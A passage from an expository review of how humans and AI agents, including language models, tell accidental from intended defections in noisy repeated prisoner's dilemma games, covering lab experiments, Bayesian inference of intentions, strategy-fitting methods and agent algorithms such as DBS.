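Leniency was much more common with noise than without it. It was also much more common at the three higher benefit levels, where cooperation can be an equilibrium, than at the lowest, where it can't. Many players explained afterwards that they had assumed a first defection was an error.

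The researchers estimated that, at the highest benefit, a lenient player who retaliated only after two defections in a row would score 29.7 points a match, compared with 21.0 for a player who always defected. At the lowest benefit, the lenient player would score 1.5 points, compared with 3.7 for always defecting.

People were somewhat more lenient at an error rate of 1/16 than at 1/8, which surprised the researchers. With rarer errors, a defection might seem more likely to be deliberate, but people also opened with cooperation more often at 1/16, in 87% of matches compared with 76% at 1/8. If those figures count intended choices, a first-round defection had about a 31% chance of being accidental at either error rate. That would explain why people were no more lenient at 1/8, but not why they were less lenient.

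Camerer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2016 and found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as Fudenberg and colleagues reported.

The leniency and forgiveness rates may still include some noise. Rand and colleagues, who reused part of the data, explain that these measures use realised actions in games where intentions were hidden. This is correct for the partner's actions, since those are what players saw, but it can misrepresent the player's own earlier defection. If noise flips a patient player's cooperation just after the partner defects, the player will appear to retaliate, and their next cooperation will count as forgiveness.

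It is less clear whether the final response is also a realised action. If it is, the conversion formula lowers the estimate of forgiveness at the smallest benefit from 15% to about 3%, so most of the measured forgiveness would be noise. At the largest benefit, forgiveness would fall from 32% to 26%, while leniency would rise from 66% to 71%. Fudenberg and colleagues' data are public, so other researchers may be able to settle the question.

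### When players can see intentions

Rand and colleagues kept the same rules and the error rate of 1/8, but the screen now showed both what each player had chosen and what had happened. They tested a low benefit of 3 points and a high benefit of 8. The instructions called the actions A and B so that words like "defect" wouldn't influence the players.

The analysis covers 338 people, of whom 84 could see intentions. The others were controls who played with hidden intentions or without errors. Because 210 of these controls came from the earlier study, the researchers didn't assign people at random to visible or hidden intentions. The studies also paired players differently, although the researchers cite evidence from many experiments that this makes little difference.

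In theory, visible intentions should matter most at the low benefit. Suppose two grim-trigger players respond only to intended defections. Their matches last eight rounds on average, and after allowing for flips they expect 0.875 points a round, or 7 points in total. A player who always defects against such a partner expects 2.375 points in the first round and 0.125 in each later round, or 3.25 in total, so cooperation is clearly better.

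If intentions are hidden, the players have to respond to realised defections, and their cooperation ends at the first flip. Their expected total falls to about 3.27 points. A player who deliberately defects in the first round can now expect about 3.47, so the players no longer have an incentive to keep the agreement to cooperate. No other strategies can sustain cooperation, because always defecting is the only equilibrium in this version of the game. At the high benefit, cooperation can be an equilibrium whether or not intentions are visible.

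| | Intentions visible | Intentions hidden | No errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low benefit | 60% | 32% | 49% |
| High benefit | 75% | 59% | 78% |

Visible intentions raised cooperation by 28 percentage points at the low benefit and 16 at the high benefit. With intentions visible, cooperation did not differ significantly from its level in games without errors, even at the low benefit, where it was 11 points higher.

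### What the cooperation rates count

The paper doesn't state outright whether these rates count intended or realised actions, but its regression tables show that the rates for visible intentions count intended ones. At the high benefit with intentions visible, the partner had intended to cooperate in 915 of the 1,208 cases that followed an earlier round, or 76%, which is close to the reported 75%. If the 75% counted realised actions, the intended rate would have been about 83%. At the low benefit, the corresponding count is 795 of 1,300, or 61%, which is close to the reported 60%.

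The rates for hidden intentions probably do as well, since the researchers analysed them in the same way and describe the data as cooperation choices. On that assumption, converting every rate to realised cooperation at an error rate of 1/8 gives:

| | Intentions visible | Intentions hidden | No errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low benefit | 57.5% | 36.5% | 49% |
| High benefit | 68.8% | 56.8% | 78% |

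In realised actions, visible intentions raise cooperation by 21 points instead of 28 at the low benefit, and by 12 instead of 16 at the high benefit. People's choices changed just as much, but execution errors at this rate shrink any difference by a quarter.

With visible intentions, people chose to cooperate as often as in games without errors, but after the conversion, realised cooperation at the high benefit was still about nine percentage points lower. Each realised cooperation adds 6 points to the pair's total, so players averaged about 4.1 points a round with visible intentions, 3.4 with hidden intentions and 4.7 without errors.

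If the rates for hidden intentions were realised rates, the intended rates would be 26% and 62%. Visible intentions would then have raised intended cooperation by 34 and 13 points, so the main finding doesn't depend on the assumption.

### How people used intentions and outcomes

When the partner's intended and realised actions differed, 82% of people's next choices matched the intention (84% at the low benefit and 80% at the high). A high match rate does not by itself show that people paid attention to intentions. At the high benefit, about three-quarters of intended actions were cooperative, so about three-quarters of the flips turned cooperation into defection. Someone who always cooperated would have matched the partner's intention in all of those cases, for a match rate of about 75%.

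Comparing the two kinds of accident gives more convincing evidence. People were far more willing to cooperate with a partner who had intended to cooperate but accidentally defected than with one who had intended to defect but accidentally cooperated. The published figures imply that, at the high benefit, people cooperated about 85% of the time after an accidental defection but only 36% after an accidental cooperation. At the low benefit, the rates were 78% and about 7%.

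Realised actions still had some influence. At the low benefit, people cooperated 92% of the time when their partner had both intended to cooperate and done so, compared with 78% after an accidental defection. Rand and colleagues fitted a list of possible strategies to people's choices and identified 15% of players as "punitive". They estimated that these players retaliated only after two consecutive rounds in which their partner had either intended or carried out a defection, and then defected twice.

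There is weaker evidence for the "tolerant" 19% at the high benefit, who retaliated only if their partner had both intended to defect and done so. People cooperated 36% of the time after a failed attempt to defect and 28% after a successful one, but that gap could easily be due to chance.

The researchers suggest that tolerance is a way to show willingness to cooperate when there is a lot to gain from it. They offer two explanations for punitive behaviour, which the data can't separate. Some people may dislike earning less than their partner, even by accident. Others may worry that a partner who has just defected by accident expects retaliation and will now defect on purpose.

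About three-quarters of players at the low benefit and 69% at the high benefit used strategies that ignored realised actions. These include players who always defected (18% and 10%) and a few who always cooperated, all of whom also ignored intentions. A little over half of players at each benefit used strategies that responded only to intentions.

The share of players using both intentions and outcomes rose with experience, from 9% in the first four matches to 19% in the last four at the low benefit, and from 4% to 19% at the high benefit. They lost little by using both, since the tolerant strategy would have earned 37.5 points a match, compared with 37.7 for tit-for-tat based on intentions.

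Seeing intentions also made people less lenient. At the high benefit, leniency was 66% with hidden intentions, 55% with visible ones and 42% without errors. Players' strategies became simpler too. The share of cooperative strategies that depended on at most the previous round was 43% with hidden intentions, but with visible intentions it was 74% at the low benefit and 81% at the high benefit. Many people had apparently been looking further back to work out what their partner meant. An agent's leniency in an ordinary noisy game may likewise reflect uncertainty about its partner, so it won't necessarily be lenient towards defections it knows are deliberate.

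### Games played only once

Outcomes mattered more in experiments where people met only once. In the dice game run by Cushman and colleagues, nobody responded to the choice of die alone. Charness and Levine (2007), in *Intention and Stochastic Outcomes*, found a larger role for intentions. In their experiment, a firm chose a wage, luck raised or lowered it, and the worker could then reward or punish the firm. Workers who ended up with a medium wage responded much more favourably if luck had lowered a high wage than if it had raised a low one.

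Charness and Levine concluded that workers reacted strongly to intentions and more modestly to outcomes. Outcomes still made a considerable difference. According to Rand and colleagues, 23 of 39 workers (59%) rewarded the firm when its intention and the outcome were both good, compared with 15 of 53 (28%) when the intention was good but the outcome was bad. In the repeated game at the low benefit, the equivalent rate fell from 92% to 78%.

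One likely reason is that knowing a partner's intentions is more useful when there is a next round. A partner who defected by accident will probably cooperate next time, so retaliating risks losing a good relationship. In a single game, there is no future behaviour to predict, so a player who cared only about money would have no use for the other's intentions. Rand and colleagues suggest that people respond to intentions in single games out of a habit that benefits them in repeated ones.

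In games played only once, people can also use their response to correct the outcome. If bad luck leaves a responder with too little money, taking some from the other player makes the split more equal, whatever that player intended. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player can retaliate only by defecting in a later round, which may start a new conflict.

How the experimenter describes the randomness may also matter. In the dice game, a person knowingly chose a die that could produce a bad result, whereas in the repeated game the computer changed the action a person had chosen. Rand and colleagues tested this difference with 96 people recruited online. They described the same probabilities either as errors in carrying out a choice or as a choice between lotteries, and asked how intentional a bad result was when the player had made the cooperative choice. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average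 answer was 2.27 for errors and 3.33 for lotteries.

These experiments differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show how much of the difference in their results is due to repetition. To measure the effect of repetition, an experiment would have to change only the number of rounds, which is easier with artificial agents.

### Running the test on artificial agents

The basic test has four cases, one for each combination of the partner's intended and realised action. In each case, the evaluator shows the agent both actions and records what it chooses next. These are the choices that some simple dispositions would produce:

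| Partner intended | Partner realised | Uses intentions only | Uses outcomes only | Punitive | Tolerant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | C | C | C | C | C |
| C | D | C | D | D | C |
| D | C | D | C | D | C |
| D | D | D | D | D | D |

The evaluator should report all four cooperation rates, because the average effect of intention and the average effect of outcome can be the same for agents that behave differently. Both averages are 0.5 for a punitive agent, a tolerant agent, and an agent that switches at random between using only intentions and using only outcomes.

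Waiting for noise to produce the cases is slow. With a partner who chooses to cooperate half the time, a 100-round match at ε = 0.1 contains only about five accidental defections and five accidental cooperations. With a language model, the evaluator can write the histories directly and give it each case equally often:

1. Write a set of short histories that end in a round where both players intended to cooperate.
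2. Make four copies of each history that differ only in the partner's last intended and realised actions, with the payoffs adjusted to match.
3. State the error rate, the payoffs and the chance of another round, and use neutral names for the actions. Swap the names in half of the prompts in case the model prefers one of them.
4. Ask the model to identify what its partner chose, what happened and how many points each player received. Do this in a separate copy of the conversation, so that the questions don't influence its choice.
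5. Ask for its next action and record the answer before applying any noise.
6. Repeat the test with the partner's intentions hidden, without errors, and with the model told that the next round is the last.

The last variation changes only how much future rounds matter. If the model relies on intentions because they help it predict its partner, it should rely on them less when no rounds will follow. A model that considers only its own payoff would defect in the last round regardless of what it had seen, so a game in which it can reward or punish its partner may reveal more.

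The number of prompts should depend on the size of the effect the evaluator wants to detect. With 100 independent answers per case, a difference between 92% and 78% would be about 2.8 times its standard error. A difference between 36% and 28% would be only about 1.3 times its standard error, and the evaluator would need about 450 answers per case for an 80% chance of detecting it. Repeated answers to the same history aren't independent evidence about how the model behaves in general, so writing many histories is better than repeating a few. To calculate the uncertainty, the evaluator should resample whole histories, keeping each history's four versions together.

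Written histories can also contain moves that the agent would never have made, so an evaluator should check the results against some live matches, where the agent's earlier actions are its own.

Learning agents need a different procedure, because they can't use information that was missing from their training. The evaluator has to train one group that receives the partner's intended actions as input and another that doesn't, then compare their choices. In many simulations this would be a small change. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, for example, already uses separate variables for the intended action and the action the program carries out.

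In all these tests, the agent receives the program's record of what its partner intended. Agents outside a simulation will more often have to rely on what their partner claims. Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017), in *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, studied this in people by letting players in a noisy repeated game announce their intended actions. Most messages were honest, but most participants lied at least occasionally. The messages increased cooperation when the returns to cooperation were high and reduced it when they were low. An evaluator can study this in agents by replacing the program's record with messages from the partner, some of them false.

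## Inferring intentions from realised actions alone

An evaluator who has only realised actions should first try to recover the intended ones exactly. A language model's raw replies contain the actions it submitted. If the program and its random seed were saved, rerunning the random draws shows which actions noise flipped. If the agent was a simple program such as tit-for-tat, its rule and the realised history determine what it chose in every round. When none of these is available, the evaluator has to infer the intentions.

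### One observed defection

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a realised defection was intended. The calculation requires the noise level ε and the prior probability that the agent would choose to cooperate in that round.

Suppose the prior is 0.9 and ε = 0.1. In 100 such rounds, the agent chooses C about 90 times, and noise turns 9 of those choices into D. It chooses D about 10 times, and 9 of those choices survive. Half of the 18 realised defections were therefore intended. With a prior of 0.95, 9.5 defections would be accidental and 4.5 intended, so the probability falls to about 0.32. In general, if the prior is π, the probability that a realised defection was intended is

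(1 − π)(1 − ε) / [(1 − π)(1 − ε) + πε].

| Prior chance of choosing C | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 83% | 69% | 50% |
| 90% | 68% | 50% | 31% |
| 95% | 50% | 32% | 17% |
| 99% | 16% | 8% | 4% |

The probability that a realised D was intended is one half whenever the agent is as likely to choose D as noise is to flip a choice. Realised cooperation is much less ambiguous for a cooperative agent. If the agent chooses to cooperate with probability 0.9 and noise flips a choice with probability ε = 0.1, realised cooperation was intended 98.8% of the time.

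The prior should reflect what the agent had just seen. Suppose that, after conversion, an agent chooses C in 95% of rounds after its partner cooperates and in 20% after its partner defects. At ε = 0.1, the agent's defection has a 32% chance of being intended if its partner had just cooperated, but a 97% chance if its partner had just defected.

Evaluators should keep the probability that each defection was intended instead of labelling the defection with its likelier cause. An agent that chooses C in 95% of 100 rounds at ε = 0.1 will have about 14 realised defections. Each has a 32% chance of being intended, so someone who labels them would call all 14 accidental and conclude that the agent never chose to defect. Adding up the probabilities gives 4.5 intended defections. The agent chose to defect about 5 times, and the other 0.5 is the average number of intended defections that noise turned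 into cooperation.

An agent's actions in other rounds can also help show whether it intended a particular action. Suppose 90% of agents always choose C and the other 10% always choose D. If an agent's first realised action is D, there is a 50% chance that it is a defector and so intended that action. A second D raises this chance to 90%, whereas a C lowers it to 10%. If every agent instead chose independently each round, with a 90% chance of C, the second action would provide no evidence about whether the first was intended. The evaluator therefore needs some idea of which dispositions are possible.

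### Fitting strategies to whole histories

Economists often estimate dispositions with the structural frequency estimation method, which Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette introduced in 2011. It estimates how common each strategy is in a group of players:

1. List the strategies that players might be using.
2. Replay each player's matches and work out what each strategy would have chosen in every round, given what the player had seen.
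3. Count the rounds in which the player's choice agrees with each strategy and those in which it differs.
4. Find the shares of the strategies, and the rate of mistakes, that make all the players' records most probable.

The method assumes that each player sticks to one strategy but makes a mistake in any round with probability μ. If a strategy agrees with m of a player's choices and differs from n, a player using it would produce those choices with probability (1 − μ)ᵐμⁿ. Each player's record then has probability

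φ₁(1 − μ)^m₁ μ^n₁ + φ₂(1 − μ)^m₂ μ^n₂ + …,

where φ₁ is the share of players using the first strategy, φ₂ the share using the second, and so on. Step 4 chooses the shares and μ to maximise the product of these probabilities over all players.

For example, suppose tit-for-tat matches 18 of a player's 20 actions and always cooperate matches 15. If μ is 0.1, each extra match makes the record nine times more probable, so the record is 9³ = 729 times more probable under tit-for-tat than under always cooperate. If μ is 0.3, the factor is only about 13.

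In a laboratory, the computer can save each choice before applying noise. The flips it imposes then affect the histories in step 2 but not the choices in step 3, so the remaining disagreements count as the players' own mistakes. Rand and colleagues used this method on their 2015 data and estimated that players made mistakes in 4–10% of choices, in addition to the 12.5% of actions that the computer flipped.

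With realised actions only, both kinds of error appear in step 3. A realised action differs from the strategy's choice if the player made a mistake or noise flipped the action, but not if both happened. The combined error rate is therefore

ε + (1 − 2ε)μ.

If the execution error rate ε is 1/8, an agent whose own mistake rate μ is 4% would have a combined error rate of 15.5%, and one whose μ is 10% would have a combined rate of 20%. An evaluator who knows ε can solve for μ, but one who doesn't can estimate only the combined rate. Realised actions are also weaker evidence about the agent's strategy. With μ at 4% and the same ε, each extra agreement with a strategy makes a record 24 times more probable under that strategy if the record holds intended actions, but only about 5.5 times if it holds realised ones.

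Some disagreements that the method counts as mistakes have other causes. When a player in the experiment took more than 30 seconds, the computer chose at random, but this happened in only 163 of 28,664 decisions, so it explains little. A strategy missing from the list could explain much more, because a player who followed it perfectly could still appear to make mistakes. Suppose a player retaliates only after two defections in a row, but the list contains only always cooperate and tit-for-tat. The player's response to an isolated defection would count as a mistake under tit-for-tat, and every retaliation would count as one under always cooperate.

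Short matches may not contain the evidence needed to tell strategies apart. Tit-for-tat and always cooperate choose differently only after a partner defects. If the partner always intends to cooperate and ε = 0.1, a ten-round match has a 39% chance of containing no defection for the player to answer. The two strategies then choose C in every round, so no analysis of that match can separate them.

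### Trained classifiers

Another approach is to train a program to recognise strategies from examples. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) generated artificial matches, some without noise and others with ε = 0.05, in which players used always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat or win-stay lose-shift. They trained several classifiers to name the strategy behind each sequence of actions, then applied the best one to ten-round games between language models.

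Without noise, two standard methods, logistic regression and random forests, were more than 90% accurate. With 5% noise, their accuracy fell, while a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that reads a sequence one step at a time, was about 94% accurate. Huynh and colleagues suggest that reading the rounds in order helps the LSTM recognise the overall pattern despite an occasional stray action.

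These figures measure how well the classifiers identify artificial players that use one of the four strategies. A language model might use none of them, but the classifier has to divide its probability among the four. Huynh and colleagues analysed only games in which the classifier gave one strategy a probability above 90%. This removes games that are ambiguous between the four strategies, but not every game played by another rule. For example, grim trigger makes the same choices as tit-for-tat against a partner who always defects, so it could pass the filter as tit-for-tat.

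The paper's results are also inconsistent. Its main analysis labels 46.5% of Llama 3.1 405B's play as win-stay lose-shift, the highest share for any strategy in any model. But its conclusion describes the model as often defaulting to always defect. The main text ranks Vietnamese prompts second for always defect, while an appendix reports that they produced the most unconditional cooperation. The classifier's accuracy on artificial players can't resolve these contradictions, so its labels are weak evidence about any particular model.

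*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) handles ambiguity better. It first finds all of the same four strategies that match an agent's ten actions exactly. For example, ten rounds of mutual cooperation match always cooperate, tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift, and the paper rightly treats that set as the correct answer. An LSTM then ranks the strategies within the set, and it chooses a label by itself only if no strategy matches exactly.

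The researchers trained this LSTM on artificial matches with 0% and 5% noise. It was 98.5% accurate on new matches at those noise levels, 93.6% at 10% noise and 81.1% at 20%, compared with 25% for random guessing. When they applied it to games played by language models, 94.6% of the games it labelled tit-for-tat and 97.1% of those it labelled win-stay lose-shift fitted none of the four strategies. They therefore say that a label shows which strategy the play most resembles, and does not identify the strategy a model is using.

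### Implied error rates

The same paper's implied error rates count departures from the nearest textbook strategy. These rates varied when the researchers multiplied every payoff by a constant between 0.01 and 1,000, even though this change of units leaves the incentives the same.

| Model | Overall | Smallest payoffs | Largest payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.207 | 0.170 | 0.202 |
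| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.212 | 0.202 | 0.219 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.108 | 0.048 | 0.136 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.074 | 0.027 | 0.114 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.073 | 0.092 | 0.037 |

If the simulation flipped actions at a fixed rate, the units of the payoffs wouldn't affect the implied rate. But Gemini's implied rate nearly triples from the smallest payoffs to the largest, and Grok's falls by more than half.

A more direct reason not to treat these departures as execution errors is that the game had no execution noise. The program could still record a defection in place of a model's choice if it could not parse three replies in a row. The researchers kept the records needed to check this for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and none of its 40,000 decisions required a second attempt. Its execution error rate was therefore zero, not 0.108, and every departure was an action the model had submitted.

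A model can depart from a textbook strategy while following a plan. The models knew that each game would last ten rounds. Suppose a player plans to cooperate for eight rounds and defect in the last two, and does so while its partner cooperates throughout. Always cooperate and tit-for-tat would each mispredict the last two actions. Win-stay lose-shift would mispredict only the defection in round 9, because it repeats a defection that succeeded. The method would therefore describe the player as using win-stay lose-shift with an error rate of 0.1, even though the player made no errors in carrying out its plan.

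Another possible cause is the models' responses to their own past actions. All five models' choices depended more on their own action in the previous round than on their partner's. The difference was small for Claude and very large for Qwen. Tit-for-tat depends only on the partner's last action, so a model's tendency to repeat its own would often count as error.

The implied error rate can also be too low, because the method picks the nearest strategy after seeing the actions. A player that tosses a coin in every round has no strategy, and its actions would differ from any strategy chosen in advance in half the rounds on average. If the method could choose only between always cooperate and always defect, the player's actions would differ from the nearer one in an average of 3.8 out of ten rounds. The implied error rate would be 0.38 instead of 0.5, and adding more strategies to the list would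 lower it further.

An implied error rate is best read as a measure of how badly a list of strategies describes an agent, so it can't serve as ε in Bayes' rule.

### What language models say

Inference may still be needed when language models explain their choices in writing, because a stated plan can differ from the submitted action, which can in turn differ from the realised one. For example, a model could write that it will cooperate, submit a defection, and have noise turn the defection into cooperation.

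In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) collected nearly 32,000 written rationales from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models that played tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other and against standard strategies. In every round, each model was prompted with the full history of the match and the chance that it would end, and had to give its reasoning followed by a single letter, C or D, which was its submitted action.

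Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that the reasoning drives the models' decisions, partly on the grounds that the opponents and match lengths were too unpredictable for memorised play to be much use. This is some evidence that the models were working out what to do, but they might have done so without relying on the text they wrote. Editing the reasoning before the model gives its letter, and seeing whether the letter changes, would test more directly whether the written reasoning drives the decision.

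Rationales can also leave out important facts. In an example from the paper, a Gemini model is about to defect in round 4 against generous tit-for-tat. It notes that its opponent has defected twice and cooperated once, and predicts that "the opponent seems likely to defect as well". But generous tit-for-tat opens with cooperation and defects only in response to a defection, so its two defections must have been responses to Gemini's own in rounds 1 and 2. The rationale omits Gemini's defections, so a reader without the history could easily think that the opponent had defected first.

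In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) recorded what models said separately from what they did next. They told two copies of a model the outcome of the previous round, testing each of the four possible outcomes. Each copy decided whether to apologise, could write a message of up to 30 words, and chose a reason from a list that included remorse and repairing trust. After seeing each other's decisions and messages, both copies chose whether to cooperate. The experiments produced 8,640 records from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3.

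Apologies were an unreliable guide to both past and future actions. Claude apologised even after mutual cooperation. Mistral apologised after its partner had exploited it, then defected even when its partner cooperated. Ufeoshi and colleagues describe such cases as mismatches between language and behaviour, and avoid calling them deception.

In a second experiment, a model could offer compensation, which increased its own penalty and reduced its partner's by the same amount. After one player defected against a cooperator, apologies with compensation from GPT-5.5 and Gemini were followed by mutual cooperation, but those from Claude and Mistral were not. So even an apology that increased the model's own penalty did not reliably predict what would follow. The penalty was also fairly artificial, since the experiment ended after the next choice and the adjusted penalties had no further effect.

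An evaluator who has lost the submitted actions can still use the model's written plans. How much they help depends on how often the model writes that it will cooperate when it is about to defect. Suppose that, before reading the plan, the evaluator thinks a realised defection has a 50% chance of being intended. The model had written that it would cooperate, as it does before 95% of its cooperative choices. If it also writes this before 5% of its deliberate defections, the probability that this defection was intended falls to 5%. If it does so before 60% of them, the probability falls only to 39%. The evaluator can estimate both rates by running the same model in games that log its submitted actions.

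### What realised actions cannot settle

Suppose one player always chooses C at ε = 0.1, while another plays without noise and chooses D with probability 0.1 in each round. Both have a 10% chance of a realised defection in every round, regardless of what happened before. Their records have the same statistical properties, so no classifier or strategy estimate can distinguish them, however long the match. The same is true of a player at ε = 0.05 who independently chooses C with probability 0.944 in each round.

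The same problem affects conditional strategies. Tit-for-tat at ε = 0.1 produces cooperation after 90% of the partner's cooperations and 10% of the partner's defections. A player without noise who deliberately copies its partner's last move 90% of the time and does the opposite otherwise produces the same pattern. Language models can behave like the second player, because their answers usually involve a random draw.

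Knowing the noise level, ε, resolves the ambiguity. A player with a realised cooperation rate of 90% always chose C if ε was 0.1, but chose C only 90% of the time if ε was zero. Recording the noise level is therefore important, even when a program does not record the intended actions.

If nobody recorded ε but the agent is still available, the evaluator can run it again at several known noise levels. At every level below 0.5, a player who always chooses C has a higher expected realised cooperation rate than one who chooses D in 10% of rounds. The gap is 10 percentage points without noise and 6 points at ε = 0.2.

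The run without noise is the most informative. A single defection shows that the tested agent doesn't always choose C, and an agent that chooses D in 10% of rounds has less than a 5% chance of not defecting in 29 rounds. The partner should always cooperate, and noise should not affect its actions, so that the tested agent has no defections to react to.

The new runs have to change the original source of noise, because adding more flips doesn't help. If the evaluator flips a further 10% of the actions of the two players whose realised cooperation rates are both 90%, both rates fall to 82%. This matters outside simulations, where an evaluator may be able to add errors to a system but not remove the ones it already has.

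When the agent is no longer available, the timing of its defections may help show whether they were intended. A player can time deliberate defections according to what it stands to gain, while errors caused by noise occur regardless. Suppose that, without noise, a player deliberately defects only in the last round of every ten-round match, when its partner can no longer retaliate. Its overall defection rate is 10%, the same as the expected rate for a player who always chooses C at ε = 0.1. But the chance that noise produces a defection in the last round and none earlier is only 3.9% per match, and the chance of this happening in three matches in a row is about 1 in 17,000.

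Timing can also reveal deliberate defections among accidental ones. Over 100 matches at ε = 0.1, a player who always chooses C will defect in the last round of about 10, and has only about a 2% chance of doing so in more than 16. If a player defects in the last round of 26 matches, the conversion formula gives an intended cooperation rate of 80% for last rounds, so the player probably chose to defect in about 20 of them.

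Evaluators should decide which patterns to test before looking at the record, because anyone who tests enough patterns will by chance find one that looks deliberate. They should also account for what the player had seen, since a cluster of defections may just be retaliation. Finding no pattern doesn't show that the defections were accidental, because a player that wants them to pass for noise can choose the rounds at random.

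## Agents that infer each other's intentions

A player in a noisy game has to judge whether a defection was intended before it has the full record, because it must choose its next action straight away. That choice also affects what its partner does. Programs that make this judgement during play cope well with some partners, but in one experiment two copies of such a program often ended up defecting against each other once noise was high enough.

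### Waiting to see whether a defection recurs

Au and Nau (2006), in *Accident or Intention*, describe DBS (Derived Belief Strategy), a program that treats a surprising defection as an accident until it recurs. It works like this:

1. DBS sorts rounds by the outcome of the round before, which gives four situations. For each one, it estimates how often the partner cooperates next, giving more weight to recent rounds. It begins by assuming that the partner plays tit-for-tat.
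2. If the partner responds to a situation in the same way several times running, DBS adopts that response as a fixed rule.
3. When the partner breaks a fixed rule, DBS keeps the rule and starts counting violations. One action that fits the rule resets the count to zero.
4. If the count passes a threshold, DBS concludes that the partner has changed and learns new rules. The threshold was 4 in the most successful version.
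5. DBS picks the action with the best expected total over the next 60 rounds, assuming that its current rules stay correct.

Averaging the partner's behaviour over many rounds is not always enough to deal with noise, because flips sometimes come close together. Au and Nau calculate that in a 200-round game at ε = 0.1, a given player has an 84% chance of two flips in a row at some point and a 16% chance of three. A run like that can distort a recent average enough to end cooperation.

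Waiting also helps when noise flips DBS's own actions. DBS couldn't see these flips in the tournament, so if noise turned its cooperation into defection and a tit-for-tat partner retaliated, DBS would see a defection with no apparent cause. DBS ended the conflict by cooperating anyway.

The 2005 tournament had 165 programs playing 200-round games, and each move had a 0.1 probability of being flipped. Au and Nau entered nine versions of DBS, and seven finished in the top ten. The best, DBSz, came third with an average of 408.0 points a game, while tit-for-tat came 33rd with 388.2. Both programs above DBSz had 19 teammates that sacrificed their own scores to help them. Au and Nau also entered a program that learned its partner's behaviour without noise detection. It came around 30th in three of the five runs and around 70th in the other two. This is decent evidence that noise detection helped,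 although the program also had a different forgiveness rule.

The tournament's records of realised actions show where the points came from. These results are against the 105 programs that weren't part of such teams, with points per round calculated from the percentages. Tit-for-two-tats defects only after its opponent defects twice in a row.

| Program | Both cooperated | Only the program cooperated | Only its partner cooperated | Both defected | Points a round |
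|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBSz | 54% | 15% | 13% | 19% | 2.46 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 55% | 20% | 11% | 14% | 2.34 |
| Tit-for-tat | 33% | 20% | 20% | 27% | 2.26 |

After conversion, DBSz chose to cooperate in about 74% of rounds, compared with 81% for tit-for-two-tats and 54% for tit-for-tat. DBSz earned more than tit-for-two-tats despite cooperating less, because it wasted less cooperation on partners who defected.

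Au and Nau point out that a "hypocrite" could exploit DBS's patience by playing tit-for-tat most of the time and occasionally defecting on purpose, because DBS couldn't tell those defections from noise. Without noise, a hypocrite that got away with one defection every ten rounds would average 3.2 points a round and leave DBS with 2.7. The tournament result may also depend partly on the other entrants and the noise level, since DBS missed the top 15 in Glynatsi and Knight's ranking of tournaments with noise below 0.5.

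### Treating intentions as hidden

DBS relies on thresholds that its programmers chose. Mahadew and Shock instead use probabilities to determine how much to forgive. Their two kinds of learning agent differ in what they treat as the state of the game.

The realised-action agent's state is whatever both players were last seen to do. If noise flips the partner's cooperation, the agent registers a defection and can't represent the possibility that the partner meant to cooperate. The inferring agent's state is instead what both players last intended. It can't observe its partner's intention, so it treats the realised actions as noisy evidence. The realised-action agent uses a Markov decision process, and the inferring agent uses a partially observable one.

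Each round, the inferring agent predicts its partner's intention from what it has learned so far, then updates the prediction by Bayes' rule when it sees the realised actions. It learns the partner's rule by counting, for each combination of intended actions, how often the partner seems to have intended cooperation in the next round. Every count starts at one, so no response begins with a probability of zero. The agent revises its model of the partner only at intervals, which were 50 rounds long in games against a copy of itself.

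Both agents choose actions by active inference, a method from theoretical neuroscience. An agent scores each plan by its expected payoffs, plus how much it would reveal about the current state and the partner's rule. Against tit-for-tat at ε = 0.1, the inferring agent moved towards cooperation between about rounds 15 and 25 because cooperating revealed more about the partner than defecting did. It then kept cooperating for the payoffs. When Mahadew and Shock removed the value of information from the score, neither agent reached mutual cooperation with tit-for-tat in more than 20% of rounds.

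### The forgiveness condition

To explain when the inferring agent should forgive, Mahadew and Shock derive the largest number of defections that it can put down to noise. Let p be the agent's estimate of the chance that its partner will intend to cooperate after a round in which both did. Let h be the agent's planning horizon, the number of rounds that its plans cover. If the agent sees k defections in h rounds, the derivation compares two explanations:

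- The partner intended to cooperate in all h rounds, which has a prior probability of pʰ.
- The partner intended to defect in all h rounds, which gets the remaining probability, 1 − pʰ.

The cooperative explanation is more probable as long as k is no greater than

k* = ½ × [h + ln(pʰ/(1 − pʰ)) / ln((1 − ε)/ε)], rounded down.

In self-play, h was 5. At ε = 0.1, the average p after 500 rounds was 0.907, so p⁵ = 0.614. The log odds are ln(0.614/0.386) = 0.463, and dividing by ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.197 gives 0.211. Adding h and halving gives 2.6, so k* = 2. By this test, the agent forgives two defections in five rounds, but not three.

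| ε | p | p⁵ | k* | k* if intentions can be mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.954 | 0.790 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 0.907 | 0.614 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.761 | 0.255 | 2 | 0 |

Since k* is 2 at all three noise levels, Mahadew and Shock conclude that the agent can still tell accidents from hostility. They argue that cooperation collapses because p⁵ falls below one half, at which point the partner has probably intended at least one defection in the five rounds.

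The hostile explanation is too narrow to support this conclusion. The probability 1 − p⁵ covers every sequence with at least one intended defection, but the test treats all of these sequences as five intended defections. If p applies independently to each round, then at ε = 0.1 more than 80% of that probability comes from sequences with exactly one intended defection.

Mahadew and Shock report that a version allowing mixed intentions gives the same k* wherever cooperation survives. That comparison is labelled h = 5, but all its values of k* match h = 3. The last column of the table above applies the same method with h = 5 and gives lower thresholds. At ε = 0.1, for instance, one observed defection has a 52% chance of being accidental, and each of the four observed cooperations has a 98.9% chance of being intended. The chance that the partner meant to cooperate all five times is 0.52 × 0.989⁴,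 or just under one half, so the agent wouldn't forgive even one defection.

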